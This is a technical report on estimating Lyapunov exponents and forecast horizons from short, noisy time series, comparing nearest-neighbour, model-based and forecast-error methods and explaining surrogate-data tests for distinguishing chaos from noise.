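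Software can hide the choice of which steps to fit. The public Matlab program that Fischer and Náprstek tested fits the line to steps 15 to 78 whatever the data, and they suspected that these numbers were left over from an earlier study. For readings taken every 0.01 seconds, as in the Lorenz tests, this range runs from 0.15 to 0.78 seconds, which is mostly before the plateau that Rosenstein and colleagues found, while for yearly data it would run from 15 to 78 years.

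Fischer and Náprstek replaced the fixed range with a rule. They fitted the line to the points before the corner where the curve meets its final level. On 9,000 readings of the Lorenz system, with the same constants as above, the estimate was 1% too low when they used all three variables. When they rebuilt the state from X alone, it was 16% too low with m = 2 and 21% too low with m = 3. They describe these values as reasonably accurate, but forecast horizons calculated from the last two would be 19% and 27% too long. One likely cause is that a fit extending to the corner includes the bend before it.

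*Lyapunov Exponents*, a set of lecture slides from University Hospital Bonn, lists the analyst's ability to pick the region of exponential growth after seeing the curve as an advantage of the method, and warns about "wishful thinking". Several precautions make such wishful thinking less likely.

**Plotting the local slope.** Almost any smooth rising curve looks straight over a short stretch, but a plot of its slope shows whether the slope is constant or just changing slowly. L1D2 calculates the local slope automatically by fitting a line to seven neighbouring points at a time, although Rosenstein cautions that seven may not suit every application. For the Lorenz series above, seven points span 0.06 seconds, about an eighth of an oscillation, so any oscillations in the curve would appear in full. A window as long as one oscillation averages them out. The analyst also has to follow the pairs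 far enough to see the curve level off. Rosenstein notes that following them too briefly can hide the straight section, while following them too long only slows the calculation.

The calculation is worth repeating for several values of m, because Hegger and colleagues accept a slope as an estimate of λ only if it is the same for all m above some value. A straight section that appears at m = 4 but has a different slope at m = 5 and m = 6 is more likely to be an accident of the embedding. Plotting all the curves together makes the slopes easy to compare, because the straight parts should be parallel even though the curves start at different heights.

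**The fitting range should follow a stated rule.** For example, the analyst could start the fit one embedding window after the beginning and stop where S is 1 below its final level, which is where the typical distance is 37% of its final value. This is still a compromise, because the slope for the tent rule is 13% too low at the stopping point. A different rule may suit another system better. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing which slopes it produces, apply it to every m and every record in the study, and report it. Moving both ends of the range a little then shows how much the estimate depends on the rule.

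The standard error that regression software reports for the slope is far too small, because neighbouring points on the curve come from the same pairs one step apart. The pairs also overlap, since if yₙ is the nearest vector to yᵢ, then yₙ₊₁ is often the nearest to yᵢ₊₁. Thousands of pairs may therefore amount to only a few dozen independent close returns. The spread of estimates across plausible values of m, τ and the fitting range is a better measure of uncertainty, although it misses any bias that all the estimates share.

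Sometimes the curve has no straight section. Hegger and colleagues calculated it for a record of human breathing, and it bent throughout. They judged that the data supported no reasonable conclusion about an exponent. They also suggested redrawing such a curve with a logarithmic time axis to see whether distances grow as a power of time. Random drift, for instance, makes distances grow as the square root of time, and a short piece of that curve can look like exponential growth.

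A regression program still returns a slope in such cases. *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical Systems using Persistent Homology* (Krishnamoorthy and Thompson, 2026) reports a fitted slope of 0.7 for a periodic version of the Lorenz system, whose true largest exponent is zero.

A good record can provide an independent check of the estimate. Hegger and colleagues analysed the output of a carbon dioxide laser in two ways. The successive peaks gave a clear straight line and an exponent of 0.38 per peak. The full signal, sampled every microsecond, gave a wavier line with a slope of about 0.007 per microsecond, which is equivalent to 0.37 per peak because the peaks were 52.2 microseconds apart on average. The two curves have different jumps, waves and fitting ranges, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than a good fit to either one.

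### Following one trajectory

The older method of Wolf and colleagues imitates the calculation used when the equations are known. It starts with the first delay vector and its nearest neighbour, a distance L apart, and follows both for a fixed time, after which they are L′ apart. It then keeps the main trajectory but replaces the neighbour with a closer one that lies in nearly the same direction as the old one, and repeats the process. The estimate is the sum of ln(L′/L) over all stages, divided by the total time.

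Replacing the neighbour keeps the separation small, so the method does not need a long straight section. But finding a new neighbour in the right direction requires many candidates, and the analyst must choose the time between replacements, the minimum and maximum distances, and the maximum change of angle. For the Lorenz system, Wolf and colleagues calculated that a change of 19 degrees at each replacement causes an error of about 10% if each pair is followed for one orbit.

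A false neighbour makes L′/L very large and so raises Wolf's estimate, but in Rosenstein's method it mostly adds to the jump and lowers the slope. True neighbours can cause the same problem near the boundary between the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor, where a pair may move to opposite lobes almost immediately. Wolf and colleagues had an operator watch the attractor on a screen and avoid replacements in that region. With 8,192 readings, the operators came within 3% of the true exponent and the automatic program within 5%.

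Wolf's method makes less use of the data than Rosenstein's. With 5,000 Lorenz readings and a replacement after every half-second swing, it measures about 100 growth ratios, while Rosenstein's method averages over several thousand overlapping pairs. Wolf's method also returns a single number even if the separations never grew exponentially, so the analyst has to check whether the value stays the same when the settings change. When Fischer and Náprstek tried a Matlab version of it on the rolling ball, the estimate did not converge.

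For a short record, Rosenstein's method is the better choice. Wolf's method is more useful when the record is long and clean and the analyst wants more than the largest exponent. It can follow three points instead of two and measure how fast the area of the small triangle they form grows, which gives the sum of the two largest exponents.

### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Holger Kantz published a method in 1994 that is very similar to Rosenstein's but follows every neighbour within a chosen distance ε instead of only the nearest. In the version that Hegger and colleagues give, the curve is

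S(k) = mean over i of ln( mean over neighbours n of |x(i + k) − x(n + k)| )

The inner average smooths out fluctuations between individual pairs. The analyst can also set ε above the measurement noise and check that the slope stays the same over a range of ε, a test that Rosenstein's method doesn't offer. A few hundred starting vectors can be enough for the outer average.

The disadvantage of neighbourhoods is that they include more distant vectors, which leaves separations less room to grow. With 300 vectors on an attractor of dimension 2, the nearest neighbour is typically at about 6% of the attractor's size, but a neighbourhood with ten members has to extend to about 18%. Ignoring the jump, separations that start at 6% can grow by a factor of 17 before they reach the size of the attractor, which takes 2.8 Lyapunov times. Those that start at 18% can grow by a factor of only 5.5, which takes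 1.7. Hegger and colleagues mention ten neighbours as a possible minimum for keeping a starting vector, but warn that dropping vectors with fewer may bias the estimate against rarely visited parts of the attractor.

Kantz's version is therefore better when the record contains several thousand readings or when noise makes the nearest neighbours unreliable. With a few hundred fairly clean readings, following only the single nearest neighbour leaves more of the curve to fit. Running both methods takes little computation, and a large disagreement between them suggests the straight section is doubtful.

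### Fitting a model and using its derivatives

If the rule is known, λ can be calculated without searching for neighbours. For the logistic map, λ is the average of ln|4 − 8x|, the logarithm of the absolute value of the rule's slope, along the trajectory. Model-based methods estimate the rule from the data and then do the same calculation.

With several lagged values, the slope becomes a table of partial derivatives, the *Jacobian matrix*. In the Hénon map, x' = 1 − 1.4x² + 0.3 × (previous x), a small error e in the present value and a small error e₀ in the previous one produce the next error

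e' = −2.8x e + 0.3 e₀

The analyst starts with any small error, applies this rule at every reading in the record, using the measured x each time, and averages the growth in the error's logarithm. Because the error is hypothetical, it can stay infinitely small and never saturates, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a straight section.

Ellner, Nychka and Gallant (1992), in *LENNS, a program to estimate the dominant Lyapunov exponent*, fit the rule with a small neural network. They assume that the data follow

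x(t) = f(x(t − 1), …, x(t − d)) + σe(t)

where e(t) is a random shock and σ its size. The shocks are part of the system's motion, as when a hard winter reduces an animal population and the next generation starts from the reduced number. They differ from measurement errors, which leave the system itself unchanged.

Such shocks distort the estimates from Rosenstein's, Wolf's and Kantz's methods, because two similar states receive different shocks and move apart even if the rule itself pulls them together. With the rule x' = 0.5x + shock, every error halves at each step and λ is −0.69, yet nearest neighbours still separate until they are as far apart as two values picked at random. Ellner and colleagues point out that estimates based on following pairs are therefore too high. Their method measures how f responds to a small error when both runs receive the same shocks. It can return a negative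 exponent, which means that the system damps disturbances. Ellner, Gallant and colleagues showed in *Convergence Rates and Data Requirements for Jacobian-Based Estimates of Lyapunov Exponents* (1991) that, for deterministic systems with added random shocks, estimates of this kind approach the true exponent as the record grows.

The subjective choice is now the complexity of the model. A network with k units and d lags has k(d + 2) + 1 adjustable parameters, so four units and three lags require 21. A network with too few units cannot reproduce the rule, and one with too many fits the shocks as if they were part of it, which distorts the estimated derivatives. LENNS compares networks by criteria that reward accurate prediction and penalise extra parameters. One of these, the Bayesian information criterion, tends to choose overly complex networks when the data are linear with noise. Ellner and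 colleagues found that a stricter version of cross-validation was less prone to this.

Another problem is that, when data are densely sampled, a model can predict the next reading very well without capturing the long-term motion, as Gross's linear model did. Ellner and colleagues therefore judge models by predictions more than one step ahead.

LENNS also assumes that measurement errors are negligible compared with the variation in the data. It suits records of a few hundred accurate readings from systems that are repeatedly disturbed by random events, which are common in ecology and economics. It can also include a seasonal cycle of known length, so the analyst can compare states from different times of year. Ellner and colleagues give a limit of about 500 readings, which reflects the computers of 1992.

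Hegger and colleagues warn that methods that fit a model to the data produce a full set of exponents even from random data, for which the exponents are meaningless. Even on a clean laser record, estimates of the largest exponent ranged from 0.27 to 0.32, depending on the type of model and the number of neighbours used to fit it. Following pairs directly gave 0.30 ± 0.02. The second exponent was much less certain, with estimates from −0.40 to −0.68.

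### Reading the exponent from forecast errors

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025) use a trained predictor as another way to observe error growth. They train a standard machine-learning model on part of the record to predict the value N steps ahead, separately for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each N, they average the logarithm of the error on the rest of the record. The slope of this average against N estimates λ. The small error of the one-step forecast serves as the initial separation.

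This approach is similar to Rosenstein's. The predictor that performed best overall was *k-nearest neighbours*, which finds the most similar past values and averages what followed them. If it uses only one neighbour, its forecast error is the distance between the two stretches of data after N steps, and step 4 of Rosenstein's algorithm averages the logarithm of that distance. The fitting range matters here too. Velichko and colleagues got the best results by fitting the first four to seven values of N, because the error levels off once it is as large as the normal variation in the data.

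They tested the method on the logistic map and three other maps of one variable, with 500 settings of each. For positive exponents, the estimates matched the true values with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99, even for series of about 450 values. However, they chose the predictor, the input length and the number of forecast steps to maximise this R², which requires knowing the true exponents. An analyst with a real record could not tune the method this way and should expect larger errors.

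The method does not measure negative exponents, and Velichko and colleagues leave continuous-time systems and maps of several variables to future work. In a one-variable map, a single reading gives the whole state, and they found that an input of one value usually worked best. Most real records need an embedding. The analyst can sometimes avoid the embedding by keeping only the successive peaks, as Lorenz did with Z, and as Hegger and colleagues did with the laser. But this leaves one value per oscillation, so a series of 450 values would require 450 oscillations.

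## How short and how noisy a series can be

Every method of estimating λ from a record relies on near-repeats, so the record must be long enough to contain them and clean enough to show them. *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992) gives a simple estimate of how many data points are needed.

Suppose N points lie fairly evenly over an attractor of width L and dimension D. A ball of radius r around one of them contains about N(r/L)^D of the others. If r is a tenth of the width, which is already a generous meaning of "close", a typical point has at least one neighbour inside the ball only if N × (1/10)^D is more than 1, so

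N > 10^D

The Hénon map, with a dimension of about 1.26, needs at least 18 readings. The Lorenz system needs at least 115, and an attractor of dimension 4 needs at least 10,000. A series of 50 readings is enough only for dimensions up to log₁₀ 50, or about 1.7. That rules out the Lorenz system and almost every other continuous-time chaotic system, since their attractors have a dimension above 2.

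Estimating a Lyapunov exponent λ requires a close neighbour for most of the points in the record. Estimating a dimension can use any close pair, and N readings make about N²/2 pairs, so it takes only about the square root of the number of readings needed for λ. A record can therefore be long enough to suggest a low dimension but much too short to estimate λ.

### Passing the count is not enough

A neighbour at a tenth of the attractor's width is a poor starting point because the separation can grow only tenfold before it reaches the size of the attractor. That growth takes 2.3 Lyapunov times, and the initial jump takes up part of it. For Lorenz's tent rule, the slope of the curve is 16% too low at this distance. Starting at 1% of the width would require 100^D readings, or about 13,000 for the Lorenz system.

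Rosenstein and colleagues measured how their method performs as the series gets shorter. All three series below are noise-free and have well over the minimum number of points set by the Eckmann–Ruelle count.

| System | Readings | Readings required by 10^D | Time covered (Lyapunov times) | Error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 100 | 10 | 69 | under 5% |
| Lorenz | 1,000 | 115 | 15 | +17% |
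| Rössler | 400 | about 100 | 3.6 | −61% |

The errors were only a few per cent with 5,000 readings of the Lorenz system and 2,000 of the Rössler system. The errors for the short series have opposite signs, so an analyst can't correct for shortness by adding a fixed percentage.

The errors correlate much better with the time a series covers than with its number of readings. The Rössler series has four times as many readings as the logistic one, but at ten readings per unit of time it covers only 40 units, or between six and seven turns around the attractor.

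### Longer observation or denser sampling

Counting turns instead of readings explains the Rössler result. With a proper Theiler window, neighbours come from different turns. Each turn crosses a plane cut through the attractor at one point, and these points form a set of dimension D − 1. By the same argument as before, the series therefore needs more than 10^(D−1) turns. That is about 10 for the Rössler system, and the 400 readings contain fewer than seven. The Lorenz series needs 11 or 12 swings and has about 20, so it only just passes.

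Sampling the Rössler system twice as fast would give 800 readings of the same turns, so the nearest other turn would still be around 15% of the width away. Getting those 800 readings by observing for twice as long would halve the typical gap between turns. With 1,000 readings of the Lorenz system, sampling every 0.05 seconds covers about 100 swings, while sampling every 0.01 seconds covers about 20. The slower rate still gives around ten readings per swing, enough for a sensible delay.

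Dense sampling helps reduce measurement noise. Averaging four neighbouring readings halves the noise if their errors are independent and the signal hardly changes between them. Long observation is risky because the system's rule may change before the record ends.

More readings can make an estimate worse. Velichko and Pham (2026), in *When More Data Become Less Informative*, ran the logistic map in 32-bit arithmetic from 10,000 starting values. Because 32-bit arithmetic has only finitely many numbers, the series eventually returns to an earlier value and repeats exactly from then on. In every run this happened by step 7,612. As the record grew, estimates of λ from forecast errors fell towards zero, because the predictor found earlier stretches identical to the current one, followed by the very values it had to predict. Generating the series in 64-bit arithmetic or restarting it every 100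 steps helped, but converting the stored numbers to 64 bits afterwards did not.

Velichko and Pham limit their claim to methods based on forecast errors, and few measured records repeat exactly. But their distinction between the number of readings and the number of distinct histories applies to any record. An analyst who generates test series should use 64-bit arithmetic.

### When noise sets the limit

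Noise hides everything on the attractor smaller than itself. Zeng, Eykholt and Pielke (1991), in *Estimating the Lyapunov-Exponent Spectrum from Short Time Series of Low Precision*, compare this noise scale with the smallest detail that N readings can resolve, which is about L/N^(1/D). Once the second is smaller than the first, further readings are unlikely to reveal more of the attractor's structure. Setting the two equal gives the useful length of a record:

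N ≈ (width / noise)^D

For the Lorenz system, extra readings stop bringing neighbours meaningfully closer after about 13,000 readings if the noise is 1% of the attractor's width, 480 if it is 5%, and 115 if it is 10%. Readings beyond that still average out some scatter.

Zeng and colleagues find this encouraging because it means that a noisy record need not be very long. They estimated exponents from 5,000 readings rounded to one decimal place, using only neighbours separated by more than the noise level and, in most cases, by less than 5% of the attractor's width. Their estimates of the positive exponent were 1.63 ± 0.15 for the Lorenz system (true value 1.50) and 0.096 ± 0.008 for the Rössler system (true value 0.090). Their estimates of the strongly negative exponents were far too close to zero (−3.6 instead of −22.5 for Lorenz), but a forecast horizon doesn't depend on those.

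Their "low precision" data contained little noise. Rounding to one decimal place adds an error with a variance of 0.1²/12, which gives this Lorenz series a signal-to-noise ratio (signal variance divided by noise variance) of well over 100,000. Most field measurements have far lower ratios.

Rosenstein and colleagues added noise at much lower ratios. At a ratio of 100, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the signal's, their estimate was about 26% too low for the Lorenz system and 55% too low for the Rössler system. The paper's abstract calls the method "robust" to both noise level and data set size. That may be fair for someone who only wants to know whether λ is above zero, since the estimates stayed positive, but it is not fair for someone calculating a horizon, which these errors would make 1.35 times too long for Lorenz and 2.2 times too long for Rössler.

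The cause is easy to calculate. If two states are truly a distance d apart and the noise contributes f to a typical measured distance, the measured distance is about √(d² + f²). When d grows at the rate λ, the slope of its logarithm is

λ × d²/(d² + f²)

This slope is half of λ when d equals f, and it reaches 90% of λ only when d is three times f. At a ratio of 100, the noise in the difference between two readings is about 14% of the signal's standard deviation, so the slope reaches 90% of λ at a separation of 42% of that standard deviation. The curve levels off at about 141%, the typical difference between two unrelated readings, but it starts to bend well before that, so no part of it has the right slope.

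Even weaker noise distorts the estimate if the analyst fits the whole curve. Krishnamoorthy and Thompson simulated pairs of neighbouring Lorenz trajectories, added noise of 2.5% of the standard deviation (a signal-to-noise variance ratio of 1,600) and fitted one line to the logarithm of their distance from the start. The average exponent fell markedly because the noise raised the starting distance but barely changed the final one, which flattened the fitted line.

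An analyst therefore needs to know the noise level, and the instrument's stated accuracy covers only part of it. Restrepo and Schlotthauer (2016), in *Noise-assisted estimation of attractor invariants*, estimate it from the series. They count how many pairs of delay vectors lie within a distance h of each other. When h is much larger than the noise, the count is roughly proportional to h^D, where D is the attractor's dimension. When h is much smaller, the exponent is m instead, because noise spreads the points in all m dimensions of the reconstructed space. They estimate the noise level from the distance at which the exponent changes. They also cite evidence that noise of only 2% can badly distort the standard estimates of D, so an analyst who estimates D from the same noisy record may use the wrong value in the Eckmann–Ruelle count.

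### What the errors do to the horizon

The example is again the Lorenz system, whose true exponent is 1.50 per second. The forecast horizon is the time an error takes to grow from 1% to 40% of the signal's standard deviation, which is (ln 40)/λ, or 3.69/λ. The last column uses the true exponent and replaces the 1% with the noise actually present in the readings.

| Source of the exponent | λ per second | Horizon from a 1% error (seconds) | Horizon from the actual noise (seconds) |
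|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.50 | 2.46 | |
| 1,000 clean readings | 1.75 | 2.11 | |
| Noise at a ratio of 100 | 1.11 | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| Noise at a ratio of 10 | 1.18 | 3.12 | 0.16 |

The short record makes the horizon look 14% too short. Noise makes it look longer, by 27% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. Someone who compared the two records without knowing how they were made would conclude that the noisy system was more predictable.

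At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the noise has a standard deviation 32% as large as the signal's, so a forecast that starts from the latest reading alone reaches the 40% error tolerance after 0.16 seconds, about a third of a swing. The forecaster can estimate the present state more accurately by combining several readings, but has to show that this has reduced the starting error to 1% before quoting a horizon of seconds.

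The estimate at a ratio of 10 is also slightly closer to the true value than the one at 100, probably by luck. When no part of the curve has the right slope, the estimate depends on which stretch the analyst happens to fit, so it can be more accurate for a worse record.

### Stating the uncertainty

When the equations are known, the exponent can be estimated very precisely. Schötz and Boers ran the Lorenz system with its original constants for 100,000 steps from each of 100,000 starting states and got 0.90642, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90628 to 0.90655. The published value they compare it with, 0.90563, lies outside that interval. The discrepancy is less than 0.1% and makes no difference to any forecast, but it is a small example of what goes wrong with short records, where a confidence interval describes the scatter of an estimate and can miss its bias completely.

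The same thing happened to Zeng and colleagues, who got their error bars by varying the delay and the distances that define a neighbour. For one version of the Mackey–Glass equation, using 30,000 readings instead of 5,000, each a hundred times more precise, made the error bar five times narrower. The new range, 0.00946 ± 0.00008, ended just below the accepted value of 0.00956.

**Disjoint segments.** The simplest check is to split the record and estimate λ from each part. If the estimates differ widely, no single exponent describes the record, perhaps because the system changed. But a quarter of the 1,000 Lorenz readings contains only about five swings, too few to supply neighbours. With a record this short, it is better to search all of it for neighbours and average the curve S(k) separately over the starting vectors in each quarter. The spread of the four slopes gives a rough idea of the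 sampling error.

Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths (1999), in *The bootstrap and Lyapunov exponents in deterministic chaos*, explain why this can't be a proper confidence interval. The segments come from one trajectory, so the first state determines all of them, and they share any bias. If the system was still settling down during the measurements, every segment reflects that. Exponents from short stretches also vary a great deal. Over 200 steps of the Hénon map and the Ikeda map, another textbook two-variable system, their spread was more than 10% of their average, even with the equations known.

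**Bootstrap intervals.** A *bootstrap* draws many artificial samples from the data at random, with replacement, recalculates the estimate for each and uses the spread as an interval. In 1996 the economist Ramazan Gençay proposed a bootstrap framework for Lyapunov exponents. Ziehmann and colleagues read it as multiplying the Jacobian matrices along the trajectory in random order. Gençay later told them that he had meant to take stretches in their original order. They point out that this is no longer a bootstrap.

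Shuffling the matrices gives the wrong exponent because their product depends on their order. With 65,536 matrices from the Ikeda map, the true order gave exponents of 0.72 to 0.73 bits per step, and random order gave 0.49 to 0.50. A bootstrap interval would have been very narrow and about a third too low. For the Hénon map, the shuffled values were only 3 to 5% too high, which is why earlier tests on that map had looked successful.

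The order of the multipliers affects the spread of the exponent even in one dimension, where they are numbers rather than matrices. In the logistic map, the exponent over n steps differs from ln 2 by (1/n) ln|sin 2θₙ / sin 2θ₀|, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/n across starting values. Drawing the n multipliers independently gives a standard deviation of 0.91/√n. For 100 steps, the true standard deviation is 0.013, while independent draws give 0.091, which is seven times too wide. In the real sequence, a value near ½, where errors shrink, is always followed by values near 1 and then near 0, where errors grow almost fourfold and compensate for the shrinkage, but independent draws don't preserve this pattern.

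Resampling whole blocks of consecutive readings keeps the order within each block, but *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for the Permutation Entropy* (2017) notes that it creates artefacts where the blocks join. For an analyst following pairs of trajectories, each join introduces a false jump in the system's motion.

Ziehmann and colleagues do accept one procedure close to a bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly changes each reading slightly, within the measurement error, refits the model and recalculates the exponent. The spread of the results shows how much the noise affects the estimate for this stretch of data, but it doesn't measure how far this stretch differs from the long-run average.

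**Simulated series of the same length.** Simulated series provide the most informative check because they also reveal bias. The analyst picks a system with a known exponent and a similar dimension, then generates a few hundred series that match the real record in number of oscillations, readings per oscillation and noise level. The analyst runs the whole procedure on each series, including the choice of delay, embedding dimension and fitting range. The results show how widely the estimates scatter and how far their average is from the true exponent. For 400 readings of the Rössler system, this check would have shown that the method is unreliable on such a record.

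The simulated system can also be a model fitted to the record. *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) does this for averages along a trajectory. It estimates the map that turns each state into the next, runs it from many random starting states for as many steps as the record has, and computes the interval from the spread of the resulting averages. Unlike shuffling, this preserves the order of events. However, the interval's accuracy depends on how well the map is estimated, and a short, noisy record may not be enough to estimate it well.

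The horizon needs its own range, which will be asymmetric, however the analyst obtains the range for λ. If λ is 1.5 per second ± 20%, an error takes between 2.05 and 3.07 seconds to grow from 1% to 40%, with a central value of 2.46. If the range for λ reaches down to zero, the horizon has no upper limit, and the analyst cannot conclude from the record that it is finite.

### What methods from 2025 and 2026 achieve

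Velichko and colleagues used the logistic map at many settings to test how short a series can be before their forecast-error method fails. With more than 200 values, two of their three predictors had an R² above 0.96. With 50 values, the best predictor had an R² of 0.75, and with fewer than 25, all three failed.

The true positive exponents in this test have a standard deviation of about 0.15 across settings, so an R² of 0.96 means a typical error of 0.03 per step and an R² of 0.75 means 0.075. An error of 0.075 is small enough to tell strong chaos from weak chaos, but for a map with an exponent of 0.3 it makes the estimated horizon wrong by about a quarter. These figures are a best case, because Velichko and colleagues readjusted the method at every length to fit the known answers. The logistic map also has only one variable, for which the Eckmann–Ruelle count requires just ten readings.

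Their method also needs clean data. With 10,000 values, R² was about 0.9 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, fell quickly below 27 and was close to 0.1 at 20. Velichko and colleagues measure the signal by its mean square, so these levels are ratios of 1,000, 500 and 100. This report uses the variance, which for the logistic map at full chaos is a third of the mean square, so the equivalent ratios are about 330, 170 and 33.

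Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham (2026), in *Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, estimate exponents from short runs, but they use 5,000 of them, each with a different start. With so many runs, the average error for the positive exponents of the logistic map was only 0.007. This suits a laboratory that can repeat an experiment thousands of times, but it doesn't help with a single record of a river or a heartbeat. Their check on negative exponents does transfer to such records. However straight the line looks, they accept its slope only if it agrees with the slopes found after discarding slightly more or less of the start of each run.

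For noisy data, *Watch your neighbors* (2026) trains models of chaotic systems to match how small neighbourhoods of states move, as well as single trajectories. Models trained in the usual way reproduced the Lyapunov exponents poorly as the noise increased. On Lorenz data with 10% noise, the negative exponent was affected most. Training on neighbourhoods gave the most accurate exponents of the three approaches compared. The Eckmann–Ruelle requirement still applies, because there must be enough data for the neighbourhoods to contain points.

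When a record is too short to give a usable estimate of λ, it may be more realistic to test only whether the series is chaotic. Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, train a network to predict the next change in a series from its present value, then classify the series by how well the predictions correlate with the actual changes. They report that the test still works well when the record is short or contains measurement noise. But it doesn't estimate a growth rate, so it can't be used to calculate a forecast horizon.

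## Telling chaos from random noise

Rosenstein's curve rises even for pure noise. When a long series of independent, normally distributed random numbers is embedded in vectors of m = 5 readings with a delay of one, the search finds pairs of vectors whose readings happen to match closely. Each step forward then replaces one matched reading with an unrelated one, so the distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps until all five readings are unrelated and the curve goes flat. After a large jump at the first step, the average logarithm of the distance rises by 0.69, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.14 at the next four steps. The 0.69 happens to equal ln 2, the exponent of the logistic map, but no rule drives these pairs apart; they separate only because the search picked them for being close.

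Rosenstein and colleagues tried their method on four series that are not chaotic: a sum of two sine waves, white noise (independent random numbers), band-limited noise (which contains only a certain range of frequencies) and a Lorenz series with scrambled phases. Scrambling keeps the strength of each frequency but shifts each wave by a random amount. The sum of sine waves has a true exponent of zero because neighbouring states stay about as close as they started. For the random series, they gave two warning signs: the rising part of the curve is not straight, because the distances do not grow exponentially, and it flattens as the embedding dimension m increases.

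White noise shows both signs. The steps in its curve get smaller from the start, and the average rise per step after the initial jump falls from 0.50 at m = 3 to 0.33 at m = 5 and 0.19 at m = 10. The curve is even flatter in a short record, where the matches are poor.

Noise is harder to recognise when each value depends on earlier ones. Suppose each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a random shock. Two matched readings are then 31% of their final distance apart after one step, 63% after five and 80% after ten. The distance rises in a long, gentle curve, and a short chaotic record can produce a similar one.

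### Noise that passes the embedding tests

Cao's E2 stays at 1 for independent noise, but as Matsinos notes, it essentially tests whether future values are independent of past ones. Noise with a memory fails that test too. Take a series in which

x(t) = a₁x(t − 1) + a₂x(t − 2) + shock

If two moments match in one reading, their next readings differ partly because the shocks differ and partly because the readings before the match differ. Matching two readings removes the second cause. With a delay of one, normally distributed shocks and a long series, the gap between the next readings shrinks by a factor of

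E2(1) = √(1 − a₂²)

Matching more than two readings brings no further improvement, so E2 is 1 from m = 2 onwards. Chelidze used series of this kind, which describe a damped oscillator that random shocks keep in motion, with a₂ = ρ − 1, where ρ is the strength of the damping. For his four values of ρ, the formula gives:

| Damping ρ | a₂ | E2(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.31 |
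| 0.2 | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 |

The most lightly damped of these random series looks more deterministic than the deterministic series in the worked example of Cao's method, which had an E2(1) of 0.29. If a₂ is zero, E2 is 1 at every embedding dimension, even though each value still depends on the one before it.

*On the Applicability of Low-Dimensional Models for Convective Flow Reversals* (2017) claims the opposite, that E2 accurately distinguishes correlated noise from deterministic series, but the formula shows that this is not true in general. The same paper found that E1 can make a deterministic series look random. In deterministic simulations of convection in an extremely viscous fluid, E1 kept rising without levelling off, as it does for a random series.

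The false-neighbour test has the same weakness. Hegger and Kantz designed their 1999 version to separate chaos from noise, but found that correlated noise could still leave almost no false neighbours at quite a low m. They concluded that analysts must always combine it with a surrogate data test. Chelidze reports that the original test gave virtually identical results for independent random numbers and for the oscillators with the most randomness, suggesting a low-dimensional attractor in both cases. This is partly right for the oscillators, since without shocks two readings would determine the next. But without shocks an oscillator would also come to rest, so its irregular motion is not chaos.

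Estimates of an attractor's dimension can fail too. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, discuss noise whose power falls with frequency f as f^(−α). For α between 1 and 3, standard methods give this noise a finite dimension of 2/(α − 1), although no attractor exists. The methods also give it a finite entropy (a measure of how quickly a system becomes unpredictable), which some researchers had taken as proof of chaos. In simulations of 4,000 readings, one linear and one nonlinear random process appeared to have a dimension of about 2.5. The estimate rises as the series gets longer, which would expose the mistake, but an analyst with one short record can't lengthen it.

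### The surrogate test

Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, proposed a more modest question than whether a record is chaotic. They asked whether a specified kind of noise could have produced the same result. The test has five steps:

1. State a *null hypothesis*, the simple explanation that the test tries to rule out.
2. Choose a statistic, such as the error of forecasts from past neighbours.
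3. Generate surrogate data, which are randomised copies of the record that fit the null hypothesis.
4. Calculate the statistic for the record and for every surrogate, with identical settings.
5. Rank the results, and reject the null hypothesis if the record's value is more extreme than all the others.

The usual null hypothesis is that the record comes from a *linear Gaussian process*, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and normally distributed shocks. It also allows the instrument to distort the values by a fixed one-to-one rule. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000) show why this allowance matters in *Surrogate time series*, using a series they made by multiplying each value by 0.9, adding a random shock to get the next, and then cubing every value. Both the cubed series and its surrogates have bursts, which might suggest complicated dynamics if seen in the series alone.

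To make a surrogate, the analyst uses a Fourier transform to write the record as a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitudes determine the power spectrum and therefore the autocorrelation. A linear Gaussian process has no other structure apart from its mean. The phases, which determine how the waves line up, are random in such a process. The analyst therefore keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases at random and adds the waves up again.

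The values in the new series are approximately normally distributed, even if those in the record are not. To restore the original distribution, the analyst replaces the smallest new value with the smallest value in the record, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If the record contains the values 1, 2, 5 and 20, and the new series is 0.3, −1.2, 2.0, 0.9, the surrogate is 2, 1, 20, 5.

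This replacement slightly changes the spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore start from a shuffled copy of the record and alternate between restoring its Fourier amplitudes and its original values until the order stops changing. An older method makes only one pass, which leaves the spectrum too flat when the record is short and strongly correlated. The test may then reject the null hypothesis merely because the surrogates have the wrong autocorrelation. *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* examines how the result depends on the way the surrogates are made. Plotting the surrogates' autocorrelation against the record's is a quick check.

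### Why 19 surrogates are enough

If the null hypothesis is true, the record is the same kind of series as its surrogates, so the record and its 19 surrogates are all equally likely to have the smallest forecast error. The record therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of having the smallest error by luck, which makes this a one-sided test at the 5% level. A statistic that could be unusually high or low requires 39 surrogates, because the record then has a 2 in 40 chance of having either the highest or the lowest value.

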